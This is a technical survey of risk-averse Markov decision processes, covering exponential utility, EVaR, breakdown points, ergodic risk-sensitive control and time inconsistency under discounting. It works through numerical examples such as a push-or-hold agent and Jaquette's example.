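The criterion's main weakness is that it has no fixed idea of what counts as a large loss. Doubling all rewards has the effect of doubling θ:

c_θ[2R] = 2 c_2θ[R].

At θ = 0.003, a push has a certainty equivalent of 1.36, so the agent pushes. If the designer halves the unit of reward, holding earns 2, pushing earns 4 and an accident loses 2,000. At the same θ, a push then has a certainty equivalent of about −9, so the agent holds, although only the units have changed. The designer would have to halve θ to restore the original choice.

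Petrik gives this as one reason the criterion is often impractical, along with the difficulty of interpreting θ. The dependence on scale is reasonable when the stakes themselves grow, as many people would bet 10 on a coin toss but not 10,000. It is a problem when the scale of rewards is arbitrary, because θ then has no meaning of its own. The inverse, 1/θ, is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the reward. The agent treats losses well below 1/θ almost as a risk-neutral agent would, and its aversion grows exponentially above that. The agent switches from pushing to holding at θ = 0.0036, where 1/θ is about 280, a little over a quarter of the loss in an accident.

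### Total reward in processes that end

*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément, 2025) studies undiscounted total reward in transient MDPs. Under every stationary policy, a transient MDP eventually reaches an end state, after which there are no more rewards, and the expected number of visits to each other state is finite.

The terminal version of the running example is not transient, because an agent that always holds works forever. It becomes transient if an outside event ends the work with probability 1 in 1,000 after each period. The multiplicative equation then favours pushing for θ below about 0.0019 and holding above that. In the recoverable version, adding the same outside event leaves the switch from pushing to holding at θ = 0.0036. The switch comes at a lower θ in the terminal version because an accident there also ends the agent's later income.

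Earlier work on exponential utility in such processes required rewards to be all positive or all negative, so it does not cover a push, which can earn 2 or lose 998. Su and colleagues allow rewards of both signs.

For a given stationary policy, they collect the factors of the multiplicative equation in a matrix B and a vector b. For two states x and y in which the process is still running,

B(x, y) = q(y | x) exp(−θ r(x, y)).

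The entry b(x) is the corresponding product for a move from x straight to the end. Repeated substitution then gives

w = −(b + Bb + B²b + B³b + …).

The term Bᵏb is the contribution of all runs that end on move k + 1. The sum is finite only if these terms shrink, and Su and colleagues prove that this requires the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, to be below 1. The proof uses transience, which guarantees a path to the end from every state, so any growth in the powers of B must also appear in the sum.

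Without the factors exp(−θr), B would be the ordinary transition matrix among the running states, and a spectral radius below 1 would be equivalent to transience. Losses make these factors larger than 1. A process can therefore be certain to end and have a finite expected return, but still have an infinitely bad certainty equivalent.

### The breakdown point

The paper's simplest example has one running state and one action. Each step costs 0.2, and the process continues with probability 0.9. It lasts ten steps on average, so the mean total is −2. Here B is the single number 0.9 exp(0.2θ), which is below 1 only if

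θ < ln(1/0.9)/0.2 ≈ 0.527.

The certainty equivalent is −2.2 at θ = 0.1, −6.1 at θ = 0.5 and −8.5 at θ = 0.52. It is minus infinity from the breakdown point, at about θ = 0.527, onward.

The infinite value in this example comes from long runs, not from a catastrophe, as no step loses more than 0.2. The probability of still running after n steps falls as 0.9ⁿ, while the exponential weight on the accumulated loss rises as exp(0.2θn). Above the breakdown point, the weight rises faster than the probability falls. The mean-minus-variance rule gives −2.9 at θ = 0.5 and stays finite for every θ, so it does not reveal the breakdown. If a discount factor of 0.9 replaced the 0.9 chance of continuing, the discounted loss could never exceed 2, so no breakdown would occur.

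In the recoverable version of the running example, with the outside event, the criterion breaks down for always pushing at θ = 0.0047, even though that policy's expected total is still about 1,900. It never breaks down for always holding, because the rewards under that policy are all positive. The agent has switched to holding by θ = 0.0036, so the best achievable value remains finite. Breakdown is a serious problem for the agent only if it affects every available policy, as in a task that keeps incurring losses until it is finished.

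### Why a stationary policy is enough

Su and colleagues prove that some deterministic stationary policy attains the best achievable value whenever that value is finite. Intuitively, past rewards cancel and θ never changes, so the agent faces the same problem every time it returns to a state. In the transient version of the running example, "push 1,000 times, then hold for ever" therefore cannot beat the better of the two stationary policies, although plans of that kind were the best available under a lifetime limit on the probability of disaster.

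A full proof has to deal with two complications. First, discounting no longer guarantees that each round of the Bellman equation shrinks the error, and a single large loss can magnify it. But when the spectral radius is below 1, one can weight the states so that the weighted error does shrink. Second, the proof has to rule out the possibility that a policy that changes over time has a finite value when every stationary policy has an infinite one. Su and colleagues do this by bounding the best finite-horizon values above and below, and showing that both bounds converge to the value of the same stationary policy.

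### Computing the best policy

The three standard methods for ordinary MDPs need only small changes.

Value iteration applies the multiplicative equation repeatedly, starting with w = 0 in every running state. Since w = −exp(−θV), this amounts to assuming that an unfinished run will turn out infinitely well. The values then fall from round to round until they settle, which can take many rounds near the breakdown point. In the one-state example, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 44 rounds in the risk-neutral case and about 860 at θ = 0.5.

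Policy iteration evaluates each stationary policy by solving the linear equations w = Bw − b. It must start from a policy with a finite value, and Su and colleagues acknowledge having no practical way of finding one. Solving the equations for a policy without a finite value can give a meaningless answer. In the one-state example at θ = 0.6, the solution is w = 7.6, although w can never be positive.

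The linear program looks for the smallest values of w, measured by their sum over all states, that satisfy

w(x) ≥ Σ B_a(x, y) w(y) − b_a(x) for every state x and action a, with the sum over the running states y.

The optimal w satisfies these constraints with equality for the best action in each state. Su and colleagues recommend this method as fast and convenient. All three methods have numerical problems when losses are very large compared with 1/θ. For the accident in the running example, exp(998θ) is too large for double precision when θ is above about 0.71.

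These methods need the transition probabilities. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) adapts Q-learning to an agent that does not have them. After each step, the agent calculates its surprise z, which is the reward plus its estimate for the next state, minus its estimate for the state and action it started from. Ordinary Q-learning moves the old estimate by ηz, where η is a small step size. The new method moves it by η(1 − exp(−θz)). At θ = 0.005, a surprise of −1,000 lowers the estimate by about 147η, while a surprise of +1 raises it by about 0.005η. The estimate settles at the certainty equivalent, where these movements average out to zero.

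The method converges to the optimal values under suitable conditions, but breakdown is hard to detect from experience. If z leaves a range estimated in advance, the algorithm returns minus infinity, on the assumption that θ is too high. A run of bad luck can also push z out of this range, and the paper leaves open how to distinguish the two cases.

### Entropic value-at-risk

An agent's designer may find it easier to choose a probability than to choose θ. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) starts from a standard bound on the probability of a low return. For any level t and any θ above zero,

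P(R ≤ t) ≤ exp(θt) E[exp(−θR)].

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen probability α and solving for t gives t = c_θ[R] + (ln α)/θ. The return then falls to t or below with probability at most α. Each θ gives a different guarantee of this kind, and EVaR is the best of them:

EVaR_α[R] = the largest value of c_θ[R] + (ln α)/θ over all θ > 0.

The second term is negative and corrects for α. When no single θ attains the maximum, EVaR is the limit that the values approach.

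Petrik orders three tail measures as value-at-risk (VaR) ≥ conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) ≥ EVaR. VaR is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α of returns from the rest, and CVaR is the average over that worst fraction. In the one-state example at α = 10%, the three measures are about −4.4, −6.4 and −9.4. EVaR is the most cautious of the three, but it is always finite in a transient MDP because the maximum over θ includes values below the breakdown point.

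*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) equivalently defines EVaR as the lowest mean return over all probability models whose relative entropy from the original is at most −ln α. This definition makes the choice easy to calculate for a series of pushes in the recoverable version. Raising the hazard from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, where pushing loses its advantage, adds about 0.0014 nats of relative entropy per push. At α = 5%, the limit for the whole series is about 3 nats, so the agent holds if it plans for fewer than about 2,100 periods and pushes if it plans for more.

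Unlike the exponential criterion, EVaR thus makes a favourable gamble more acceptable when the agent can repeat it. But EVaR does not satisfy the tower property, so an agent that planned for 3,000 periods and then reconsidered with 1,000 left would switch to holding.

### Is value-at-risk coherent?

EVaR also removes the dependence on the scale of rewards, because doubling the return doubles its EVaR. A coherent risk measure must scale in this way. It must also never rate a return as riskier than one that is worse in every case, adding a sure amount to a return must reduce the risk by that amount, and the risk of two combined positions must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. The exponential criterion is not coherent because it fails the scaling requirement.

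A summary table in the paper by Su and colleagues wrongly lists VaR as coherent as well. Suppose an investment loses 1,000 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing. At α = 5%, its VaR is zero. Two such independent investments lose at least 1,000 in total with probability 7.8%, so their combined VaR is 1,000. This is more than the sum of their separate VaRs, which a coherent measure doesn't allow.

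Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite the textbook by Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied for the result that CVaR is the smallest convex risk measure that is never below VaR, with both measured as losses. This indirectly confirms that VaR is not coherent. Every coherent measure is convex, so if VaR were coherent, it would be the smallest such measure and would equal CVaR, but the two generally differ. Petrik, a co-author of the paper, also marks VaR as not coherent in his slides. The mistake does not affect the paper's theorems, which concern the exponential criterion and EVaR.

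### Solving EVaR with a grid

EVaR lacks the tower property, so it has no Bellman equation of its own. *RASR* (2022) gave a method for solving discounted problems without one. Since EVaR is a maximum over θ, the agent can solve the exponential problem for many values of θ, add the correction (ln α)/θ to each result and keep the best. An EVaR-optimal policy is therefore also optimal for the exponential criterion at some θ. In the transient case, that policy can be stationary.

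Su and colleagues use the same reduction for total reward. To come within δ of the true optimum, the agent needs only finitely many values of θ, spaced so that

1/θ_(k+1) = 1/θ_k − δ/ln(1/α).

The spacing works because the certainty equivalent never rises as θ grows, so between neighbouring grid points only the correction can improve, by at most δ. The grid can stop at θ = ln(1/α)/δ, where the correction is no larger than δ. It must start at a θ small enough that the best certainty equivalent is within δ of the best mean. In the one-state example with α = 10% and δ = 0.1, starting at θ = 0.05 is low enough and gives about 460 grid points. The best θ is about 0.42, somewhat below the breakdown point.

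Petrik's slides compare seven methods on five discounted test problems. The EVaR method scored best on four, and the risk-neutral policy was slightly ahead on the fifth. The slides give no error margins, so the small differences may not mean much.

### A gambler who can quit

An earlier version of the paper on total reward, *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024), demonstrates the method on a gambler's-ruin problem. The gambler's starting capital is equally likely to be any whole number of units from 1 to 7. In each round, the gambler either quits or bets a whole number of units, and a bet wins with probability 0.68 and otherwise loses. The game also ends when the capital reaches 7 or zero. The return is the final capital, except that going broke counts as −1.

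A one-unit bet raises expected exponential utility if exp(θ) is below 0.68/0.32, or θ is below about 0.75. Larger bets are never better than a series of one-unit bets, because the odds favour the gambler and smaller bets give those odds more time to take effect. With only one unit left, a lost bet counts as a loss of 2 instead of 1, so the gambler should quit if θ is 0.35 or higher. Across all values of θ, this leaves only three candidate policies under EVaR.

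| α | Best policy | Chance of going broke | Mean return | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Bet one unit until the game ends | 12% | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | Bet one unit until the game ends | 12% | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | Bet one unit, but quit when only one is left | 0 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | Quit at once | 0 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

As α falls, the gambler's caution increases in two jumps, at about 0.52 and 0.39. The first eliminates bankruptcy and lowers the mean return by 0.6. The second lowers the mean return by another 1.4. The worst outcome is still a final capital of 1, but its probability falls from 26% to 14%. At α = 0.4, betting is only slightly better than quitting at once, with an EVaR of 1.60 against 1.57, and at α = 0.38 the gambler never bets.

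## The long-run rate of exponential cost

If a process never ends, its total reward usually grows without limit, and so does the certainty equivalent of that total. As with expected return, one remedy is to divide by the number of periods. Research on this version mostly counts costs, so larger values are worse and a reward of r is a cost of −r. If c(X_t) is the cost in period t, the long-run (or "ergodic") risk-sensitive cost is

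λ = the limit, as T grows, of (1/(θT)) ln E[exp(θ(c(X₀) + c(X₁) + … + c(X_(T−1))))].

As θ shrinks to zero, λ approaches the ordinary long-run average cost. In the recoverable version of the running example, periods are independent, so λ is the negative of the certainty equivalent of a single push. The agent again switches from pushing to holding at θ = 0.0036.

An agent that maximises (1/θ) ln E[exp(θ × total reward)] with θ > 0 seeks risk, because this objective gives extra weight to runs with high reward. Biswas and Borkar therefore treat this kind of reward maximisation as a separate problem from cost minimisation.

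The criterion also fits wealth that multiplies, because the logarithm of wealth adds up from period to period. Biswas and Borkar describe investors who maximise the long-run value of V^γ/γ, where V is wealth and γ is below 1 but not zero. With γ = −θ, this is the exponential criterion applied to ln V, and the Kelly rule is the limit at θ = 0. For an even-money bet that wins with probability 0.55, the best stake f satisfies

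(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (0.55/0.45)^(1/(1+θ)).

At θ = 1 the stake is 5%, half the Kelly amount. Such an investor is also far more averse to near-total losses. In the earlier example, this investor holds if an accident leaves less than about 1% of the wealth, compared with a threshold of about 10⁻⁴³ for a Kelly investor.

### The rate as an eigenvalue

For a process with finitely many states and no choices to make, λ comes from a single matrix. Let P(i, j) be the probability of moving from state i to state j, and let

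M(i, j) = P(i, j) exp(θc(i)).

We write u_T(i) for the expected value of exp(θ × total cost over T periods), starting in state i. The first period's cost multiplies the expected value over the remaining periods by exp(θc(i)), so u_(T+1) = M u_T, with u₀ = 1 in every state.

Suppose the chain is irreducible, meaning that it can get from any state to any other. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result on non-negative matrices, then guarantees that the spectral radius ρ of M is itself an eigenvalue, with an eigenvector ψ whose entries are all positive. There are positive numbers a and b for which aψ ≤ 1 ≤ bψ in every state. Multiplying by M a total of T times gives

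aρᵀψ ≤ u_T ≤ bρᵀψ.

After taking logarithms and dividing by θT, the terms with a, b and ψ vanish as T grows. What remains is

λ = (1/θ) ln ρ.

For total reward, a spectral radius of 1 or more made the criterion infinitely bad. Here ρ may be above 1, because λ measures how fast the exponential cost grows. Starting in state i instead of j adds a one-time amount of about (1/θ) ln[ψ(i)/ψ(j)] to the certainty-equivalent cost, where ψ is the eigenvector.

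### A two-state example

Suppose an accident does not cost 1,000 at once but starts a crisis that costs 1 per period. Calm periods cost nothing. A crisis begins with probability p in each calm period, and once under way it continues with probability 0.9, so it lasts ten periods on average. The matrix M is

| | to calm | to crisis |
|---|---|---|
| from calm | 1 − p | p |
| from crisis | 0.1 exp(θ) | 0.9 exp(θ) |

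Its larger eigenvalue is

ρ = ½ [1 − p + 0.9e^θ + √((1 − p − 0.9e^θ)² + 0.4pe^θ)].

With p = 0.0001 and θ = 0.05, this gives ρ = 1.000095 and λ = 0.0019, about twice the ordinary average cost.

| θ | λ if p is 1 in 10,000 | λ if p is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 0.0010 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0019 | 0.00000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.2 | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.895 |

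A rarer crisis means a much lower rate up to θ = 0.1, but from θ = 0.2 upward the probability of a crisis hardly affects the rate. The change happens around θ = ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105, where 0.9e^θ rises above 1.

A run that enters a crisis early and stays in it for T periods contributes roughly p(0.9e^θ)ᵀ to the expectation. When the logarithm of this is divided by T, p contributes only (log p)/T, which vanishes as T grows. For p = 1 in a billion and θ = 0.2, such runs dominate the expectation after about 220 periods, although the probability of a crisis that starts at once and lasts that long is about 10⁻¹⁹.

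This can determine the agent's choice. Suppose holding earns 1, pushing earns 2 but may start a crisis of this kind, and an agent in a crisis can only wait. Starting in calm, the agent stops pushing at θ = 0.0526 if the hazard is 1 in 10,000, and at θ = 0.0527 if it is 1 in a billion. A safety improvement that makes crises 100,000 times rarer therefore has almost no effect on the choice, but one that shortens crises would affect it.

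### Crises that are certain to end

Now let p be zero, so that a crisis happens at most once and calm lasts for ever after it. The ordinary long-run average is zero from either state, because the crisis will end. The exponential rate is also zero from calm. From the crisis it is

λ = 1 − 0.105/θ, if θ is above 0.105,

which is about 0.47 at θ = 0.2.

Pitera and Stettner (2023), in *Existence of Bounded Solutions to Multiplicative Poisson Equations Under Mixing Property*, use a chain of this form to show what separates the two criteria. They look for a single λ and a bounded, positive ψ that satisfy e^(θλ)ψ = Mψ. In the calm state the equation forces λ = 0. In the crisis state it then requires

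ψ(crisis)/ψ(calm) = 0.1e^θ/(1 − 0.9e^θ),

which is positive only if θ is below 0.105. The corresponding equation for the ordinary average has a solution whatever the costs are.

Their main theorem turns the example into a general limit. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that two starting states can give to the same set of next states. If Λ is below 1, the process forgets its starting point. A bounded solution exists for every process with a given Λ if and only if

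θ × (largest cost − smallest cost) < ln(1/Λ).

In the crisis example Λ is 0.9, so the limit on θ is again 0.105. A particular process may have a solution at higher θ, but no weaker condition on Λ and the costs would guarantee one for every process.

Some crises are harmless at every θ. Biswas and Borkar report that a finite chain has the same rate from every state, whatever the costs, exactly when it has one recurrent class (a set of states that the process never leaves once it enters) and always reaches that class within some fixed number of steps. A harmless crisis in a finite chain must therefore end within that number of steps. With infinitely many states, a crisis can be harmless without such a limit if long crises become rare faster than any geometric sequence. In one of Pitera and Stettner's examples, the probability that the crisis continues halves at each stage, from 1/2 to 1/4 to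 1/8, and a solution exists for all bounded costs.

The terminal version of the running example shows the opposite effect. The agent holds at every positive hazard and every value of θ, as it does under the ordinary long-run average. The immediate loss of 1,000 appears only in the matrix entry for the move from "working" to "ended", which the process makes at most once. The eigenvalues do not depend on that entry, so the rate would be the same if the loss were 1 or a trillion. The long-run rate depends on bad stretches that might go on indefinitely, and on single losses only if they can recur.

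### Choosing actions

When the agent can choose, the equation for λ and ψ becomes

e^(θλ) ψ(x) = min over a of { exp(θc(x, a)) Σ q(y | x, a) ψ(y) }, with ψ positive.

This is a nonlinear eigenvalue problem, because the matrix depends on the actions that attain the minimum. Howard and Matheson solved the corresponding reward problem for finite MDPs in which every stationary policy gives an irreducible, aperiodic chain. Biswas and Borkar state a later version that requires only that the process can get from any state to any other under every stationary policy. Under this condition, a solution exists for every θ above zero, λ is the lowest achievable rate from every starting state, and any policy that picks a minimising action in each state is optimal. The function ψ is unique once its value in one state is fixed.

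Communication under every policy is a strong requirement, and the terminal version of the running example fails it. Without it, the best rate may depend on the starting state. Biswas and Borkar give a characterisation for finite MDPs in which the mean time to reach some particular state is bounded under every stationary policy. The candidate rates g(x) must satisfy

g(x) = min over a of the largest g(y) among all states y that can follow.

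This condition does not include the probabilities of those states. An action that might lead to a state with a bad long-run rate has that rate too, even if the chance of reaching that state is one in a trillion.

Howard and Matheson used policy iteration to prove that a solution exists. Each iteration computes the current policy's eigenvalue and eigenvector ψ, then improves the policy by choosing, in each state, the action that minimises the right-hand side with that ψ.

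Suppose that in the crisis example, with p = 0.0001, an emergency repair costs 15 and ends the crisis after one period. Waiting costs 10 on average, so a risk-neutral agent waits. At θ = 0.2, waiting gives ρ = 1.0994, with ψ = 1 in calm and 995 in the crisis. The right-hand side for the crisis state is about 1,094 for waiting and e³ ≈ 20 for repairing, so the agent switches to repairing. Under the new policy, ρ is 1.0019 and ψ(crisis) is about 20. The right-hand side would now be 22 for waiting and 20 for repairing, so the procedure stops. Repairing lowers the rate from 0.474 to 0.0095 but raises the ordinary average cost from 0.0010 to 0.0015.

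The rate never increases from one round to the next, because the new policy's matrix M′ satisfies M′ψ ≤ ρψ in every state, which implies that its spectral radius is at most ρ. If there are finitely many states and actions and the chain is irreducible under every stationary policy, the rate falls strictly each round until it reaches the optimum after finitely many rounds.

*On the Policy Improvement Algorithm for Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* (Arapostathis, Biswas and Pradhan, 2019) proves a similar result for diffusions, which move continuously under random noise. The rate never rises from one round to the next and converges to the optimum, if the process returns from remote regions quickly enough relative to the costs. The paper motivates the criterion by its ability to make "rare but devastating" excursions less likely. More risk aversion does not always make them less likely. In the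 repair example, the agent repairs for θ between about 0.064 and 0.62 but waits again above that range, where runs in which a new crisis follows every repair dominate. Those runs cost 7.5 per period, while an endless crisis costs only 1.

### Infinitely many states

A queue or a reservoir may have no natural upper limit, and two properties the theory relies on then fail. The first is the uniqueness of the equation's solution. For example, a walker on the integers who moves up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, at no cost, has a rate of zero. But ψ(x) = zˣ is a positive solution for every z above zero, with e^(θλ) = 0.3z + 0.7/z. This expression takes every value from about 0.917 upwards, so the equation has infinitely many solutions, some with negative λ. Biswas and Borkar describe the same problem for diffusions, where the smallest λ that solves the equation can lie below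 the true rate.

The other assumption is that the chain is finite, which means λ can never exceed the largest cost in a single period. Now suppose that each fault in a network lasts one period, costs 1 and causes new faults in the next period, their number following a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5. Fresh faults also arrive, following a Poisson distribution with mean 0.01 per period. Each fresh fault leads to an average total cost of 2, so the ordinary average cost is 0.02 per period.

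Let α_N be the certainty-equivalent cost, over N periods, of having one more fault at the start. For a Poisson number K with mean m, E[exp(sK)] = exp(m(e^s − 1)), so

α_(N+1) = 1 + (0.5/θ)(exp(θα_N) − 1), with α₀ = 0.

At θ = 0.1, these values converge to 2.28, and the long-run rate is about 0.026. They converge for θ up to ln 2 − 0.5 ≈ 0.193, where the rate is 0.052. For larger θ, they grow without limit and the rate is infinite, a breakdown like the one for total reward.

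Theorems for infinite state spaces therefore add conditions that rule out such behaviour. A Doeblin condition requires that, from any state and under every stationary policy, the process reaches a particular state within K periods on average. For costs between −C and C, Biswas and Borkar report that the eigenvalue equation then has a bounded solution if

θC < ½ ln(1 + 1/K)/(K + 1).

For K = 10 and C = 1, the condition requires θ to be below 0.0043. The crisis that is certain to end also has K = 10, but its equation has a solution for θ up to 0.105. The condition is therefore safe but can be about 24 times too strict. For K = 1,000, it allows only θ below 0.0000005.

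A stability condition can come much closer. It requires a function of the state that is never below 1 and whose expected value shrinks by a fraction b each period outside some finite set. If costs are non-negative, θ times the largest cost must be below ln(1/(1 − b)). For b = 0.1 the limit is 0.105, as in the crisis example. If costs are unbounded, the shrinkage must grow with distance from the finite set, and faster than θ times the cost.

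Assuming near-monotone costs is an alternative to assuming small θ. Costs are near-monotone if every action outside some finite set of states costs more per period than the best achievable rate. An agent that stayed outside this set would do worse than the optimum, so good policies return towards it. The condition suits queues, where the cost rises with the number waiting, but it still requires some policy with a finite rate. The network of faults has no such policy for θ above 0.193, even though its costs rise steadily.

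### Staying in a safe set

An agent may want to keep a system within a safe set for as long as possible. If the system eventually leaves the set under every policy, the survival probability tends to zero, but the agent can still try to make it fall slowly. *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains* (Anugu, Pang and Sassone, 2026) shows how to turn a problem about exit rates into one about exponential cost.

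Let s(x, a) be the probability that the next state is still in the safe set. Replace the process by an artificial one that never leaves, by dividing the probabilities of the safe next states by s(x, a). Every path inside the set then has too high a probability, and multiplying by the factors s along the path corrects this. If Y_t and U_t are the states and actions of the artificial process,

P(no exit in T periods) = E[exp(ln s(Y₀, U₀) + … + ln s(Y_(T−1), U_(T−1)))].

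This is an exponential criterion with ln s as the cost in each period. Anugu and colleagues minimise its growth so that the process leaves the set as quickly as possible, which would be the right aim for getting out of a crisis. In the crisis example, 0.9 is the eigenvalue for the one-state set "crisis". A crisis sets the long-run rate when θ times its cost per period exceeds the rate of exit from it.

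To remain inside as long as possible, the agent maximises the same expression. The eigenvalue equation is then

ρψ(x) = max over a of Σ q(y | x, a) ψ(y), with the sum over safe states y.

In the long run, the survival probability shrinks by a factor of ρ per period, and ψ(x) gives the relative chance of long survival from each state. An eigenvalue of ρ = 0.9999 means the chance of survival halves about every 6,900 periods.

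Maximising this expectation makes the agent risk-seeking about hazard. A constant hazard of 1% per period has the same initial average as a coin toss that fixes the hazard permanently at either 0.1% or 1.9%. After 1,000 periods, however, the chance of survival is about 0.004% with the constant hazard and 18% with the coin toss. An agent that minimises the exit rate chooses the coin toss because the runs with the 0.1% hazard determine long-term survival.

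The exit rate also leaves out dangers that occur only once. Suppose one plan carries a 98% chance of immediate disaster and, if it survives, a hazard of 0.1% per period, while another carries a constant hazard of 1% per period. The first plan has the better exit rate, but it gives the better chance of survival only after about 430 periods, when both chances are around 1.3%. In the running example, the exit rate is zero both for always holding and for pushing 1,000 times and then always holding.

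### Other methods of solution

Relative value iteration avoids computing an eigenvector in every round, which makes policy iteration slow for large problems. The agent starts with any positive guess for ψ. In each round, it computes the right-hand side of the eigenvalue equation in every state, then divides the results by the value at a chosen reference state. Without the division, the values would grow or shrink by a factor of about e^(θλ) per round. The logarithm of the divisor, divided by θ, is the current estimate of λ. An early proof of convergence required a positive chance of remaining in each state under every action, which rules out endless cycling. Later work removed this condition by transforming the costs and probabilities.

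Anugu and colleagues propose a different update, which treats the reference state n as the end of a trip. For a trial value of λ, let V(i) be the lowest expected value of exp(θ × (cost − λ)), with the costs summed until the process next enters n. If V(n) is above 1, the trial value is too low, and if V(n) is below 1, it is too high. Each round of the algorithm updates both quantities:

V(i) ← min over a of { exp(θ(c(i, a) − λ)) [q(n | i, a) + Σ q(j | i, a) V(j)] }, with the sum over states j other than n,

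λ ← λ + (γ/θ) ln V(n), with a step size γ between 0 and 1.

They call this version "Jacobi-like", after a method for solving linear equations. Their "Gauss–Seidel-like" version uses each new V(i) when updating the remaining states in the same round.

Both versions provably converge geometrically for finite chains that are irreducible under every stationary policy, provided that the step sizes are small enough and the first λ lies between the optimum and the largest cost. The agent can meet the lower limit by starting with the rate of any stationary policy. The proof is harder than for ordinary average cost because V can be infinite if λ is too low, so the proof first requires showing that the estimates stay in a region where V is finite.

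Their numerical test uses a queue with room for 20, 40 or 60 customers, in which the agent chooses how hard the server works.

| θ | Capacity | Standard method | Jacobi-like | Gauss–Seidel-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 68 | 86 | 62 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 144 | 144 | 130 |
| 0.001 | 40 | 147 | 147 | 405 |
| 0.001 | 60 | 276 | 277 | 738 |

Each entry is the number of rounds until λ changed by less than 0.0001. The Jacobi-like version was mostly no faster than the standard method. The Gauss–Seidel-like version needed about a tenth fewer rounds at the higher values of θ, but more than twice as many at θ = 0.001. These counts measure accuracy only roughly, because the new methods take smaller steps as they go, and a small step also makes the change in λ small.

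Linear programming can solve the finite problem too. If all policies communicate, the best rate is at least ℓ exactly when some positive ψ satisfies

e^(θℓ) ψ(x) ≤ exp(θc(x, a)) Σ q(y | x, a) ψ(y) for every state x and action a.

Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that no policy can make the exponential cost grow more slowly than e^(θℓ) per period. For a fixed ℓ the conditions are linear in ψ, so a linear program can check whether a solution exists. The agent can then narrow down λ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Twenty checks reduce the interval to about a millionth of its original length.

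In some problems with infinitely many states, the agent can store a few numbers instead of a value for every state. In the network of faults, for example, the certainty-equivalent cost is a constant plus α_N times the number of faults. Al Ahdab and Leth (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones*, study a general class with this property. The state lies in a cone, such as the set of vectors without negative entries, and applying the Bellman equation once to a constant plus a linear term gives another function of the same form. They derive the optimal policies and values for finite horizons and for the long-run average, without requiring bounded costs. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control and its exponential version are special cases, because a quadratic function of the state is linear in a suitable matrix.

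The guarantees are less complete for risk-averse agents. Al Ahdab and Leth report uniqueness and geometric convergence for θ ≤ 0, which in their sign convention covers risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents. For θ ≥ 0, they prove that the state stays within uniform bounds under stationary policies that satisfy a further inequality.

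## Discounting and plans that are later abandoned

Total reward and the long-run rate both do without discounting, and under both the risk parameter stays the same for ever. Discounting keeps the return finite in a process that never ends, but it also weakens the agent's caution over time. The static criterion applies the exponential formula once, to the whole discounted return:

c = −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θ(r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …))].

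A reward at date t enters this formula only through the product θβᵗr_t, so multiplying the reward by βᵗ has the same effect as multiplying θ by βᵗ. The agent therefore chooses at date t as if its risk parameter were θβᵗ. This parameter tends to zero as t grows, so the agent plans to be almost risk-neutral in the distant future.

### Fading caution

In the recoverable version of the running example, periods are independent, so the agent can choose its action for each date separately. It holds while the effective parameter θβᵗ is above 0.0036 and pushes once θβᵗ falls below that. With θ = 0.01 and β = 0.99, θβᵗ is 0.00362 at t = 101 and 0.00359 at t = 102. The agent therefore plans to hold from t = 0 through t = 101 and push at every later date, which makes an accident almost certain.

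| Plan | Certainty equivalent at date 0 |
|---|---|
| Always hold | 100 |
| Always push | about −1,640 |
| Hold up to date 101, then always push | about 123 |

The third plan is not reckless when judged from date 0, because a loss of 1,000 counts as only 359 if it occurs at date 102 and as 0.04 if it occurs at date 1,000. Greater risk aversion has little effect, since multiplying θ by ten postpones the first push by only 229 periods. A higher discount factor postpones it for longer, to about date 1,000 at β = 0.999, but the agent still switches.

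The terminal version has the same problem. In the long run, whether the exponential agent accepts the hazard depends only on the discount factor, not on θ. With β = 0.99, the risk-neutral agent pushes, so the exponential agent eventually pushes too. At θ = 0.01, it holds for about 120 periods and then pushes until an accident ends the process. With β = 0.99999, the risk-neutral agent holds, and the exponential agent also ends up holding.

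Suppose the agent in the recoverable version reaches date 102 and solves its problem again, with θ = 0.01 and full weight on current rewards. Only the date has changed since date 0, so the optimal plan is again to hold for 102 periods and push afterwards. An agent that keeps reconsidering like this never pushes, although every plan it makes ends in pushing forever. Its planning is not time-consistent. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a problem time-consistent if the original solution remains optimal when the agent solves the problem again at a later stage, after some of the uncertainty has resolved.

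### Jaquette's example

Stratton Jaquette published a small example of the same effect in 1976, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through it. The process has three states, and the agent has a choice only in state 1. The cautious option gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a prize state with probability 0.1, while the bold option gives no immediate reward but leads there with probability 0.5. The prize state gives a reward of 8, the third state gives none, and the process returns to state 1 from both. The discount factor is ½ and θ is 1.

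The agent thus chooses between two gambles in every second period. At the moment of choice, the prize is worth 4. The bold gamble gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the cautious one gives 1 with probability 0.9 or 5 with probability 0.1. Their means are 2 and 1.4, so a risk-neutral agent always chooses the bold gamble. Under the exponential criterion, the cautious gamble is better if the effective parameter is above 0.456. This parameter is 1 at the first choice, 1/4 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The agent therefore plans to choose the cautious gamble first and the bold one at every later choice.

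| Policy | Expected return | Static exponential value |
|---|---|---|
| Always bold | 2.67 | 1.21 |
| Always cautious | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| Cautious once, then bold | 2.07 | 1.64 |

The best plan beats both stationary policies. But if the agent starts afresh each time it returns to state 1, it is cautious every time and gets 1.53 instead of 1.64.

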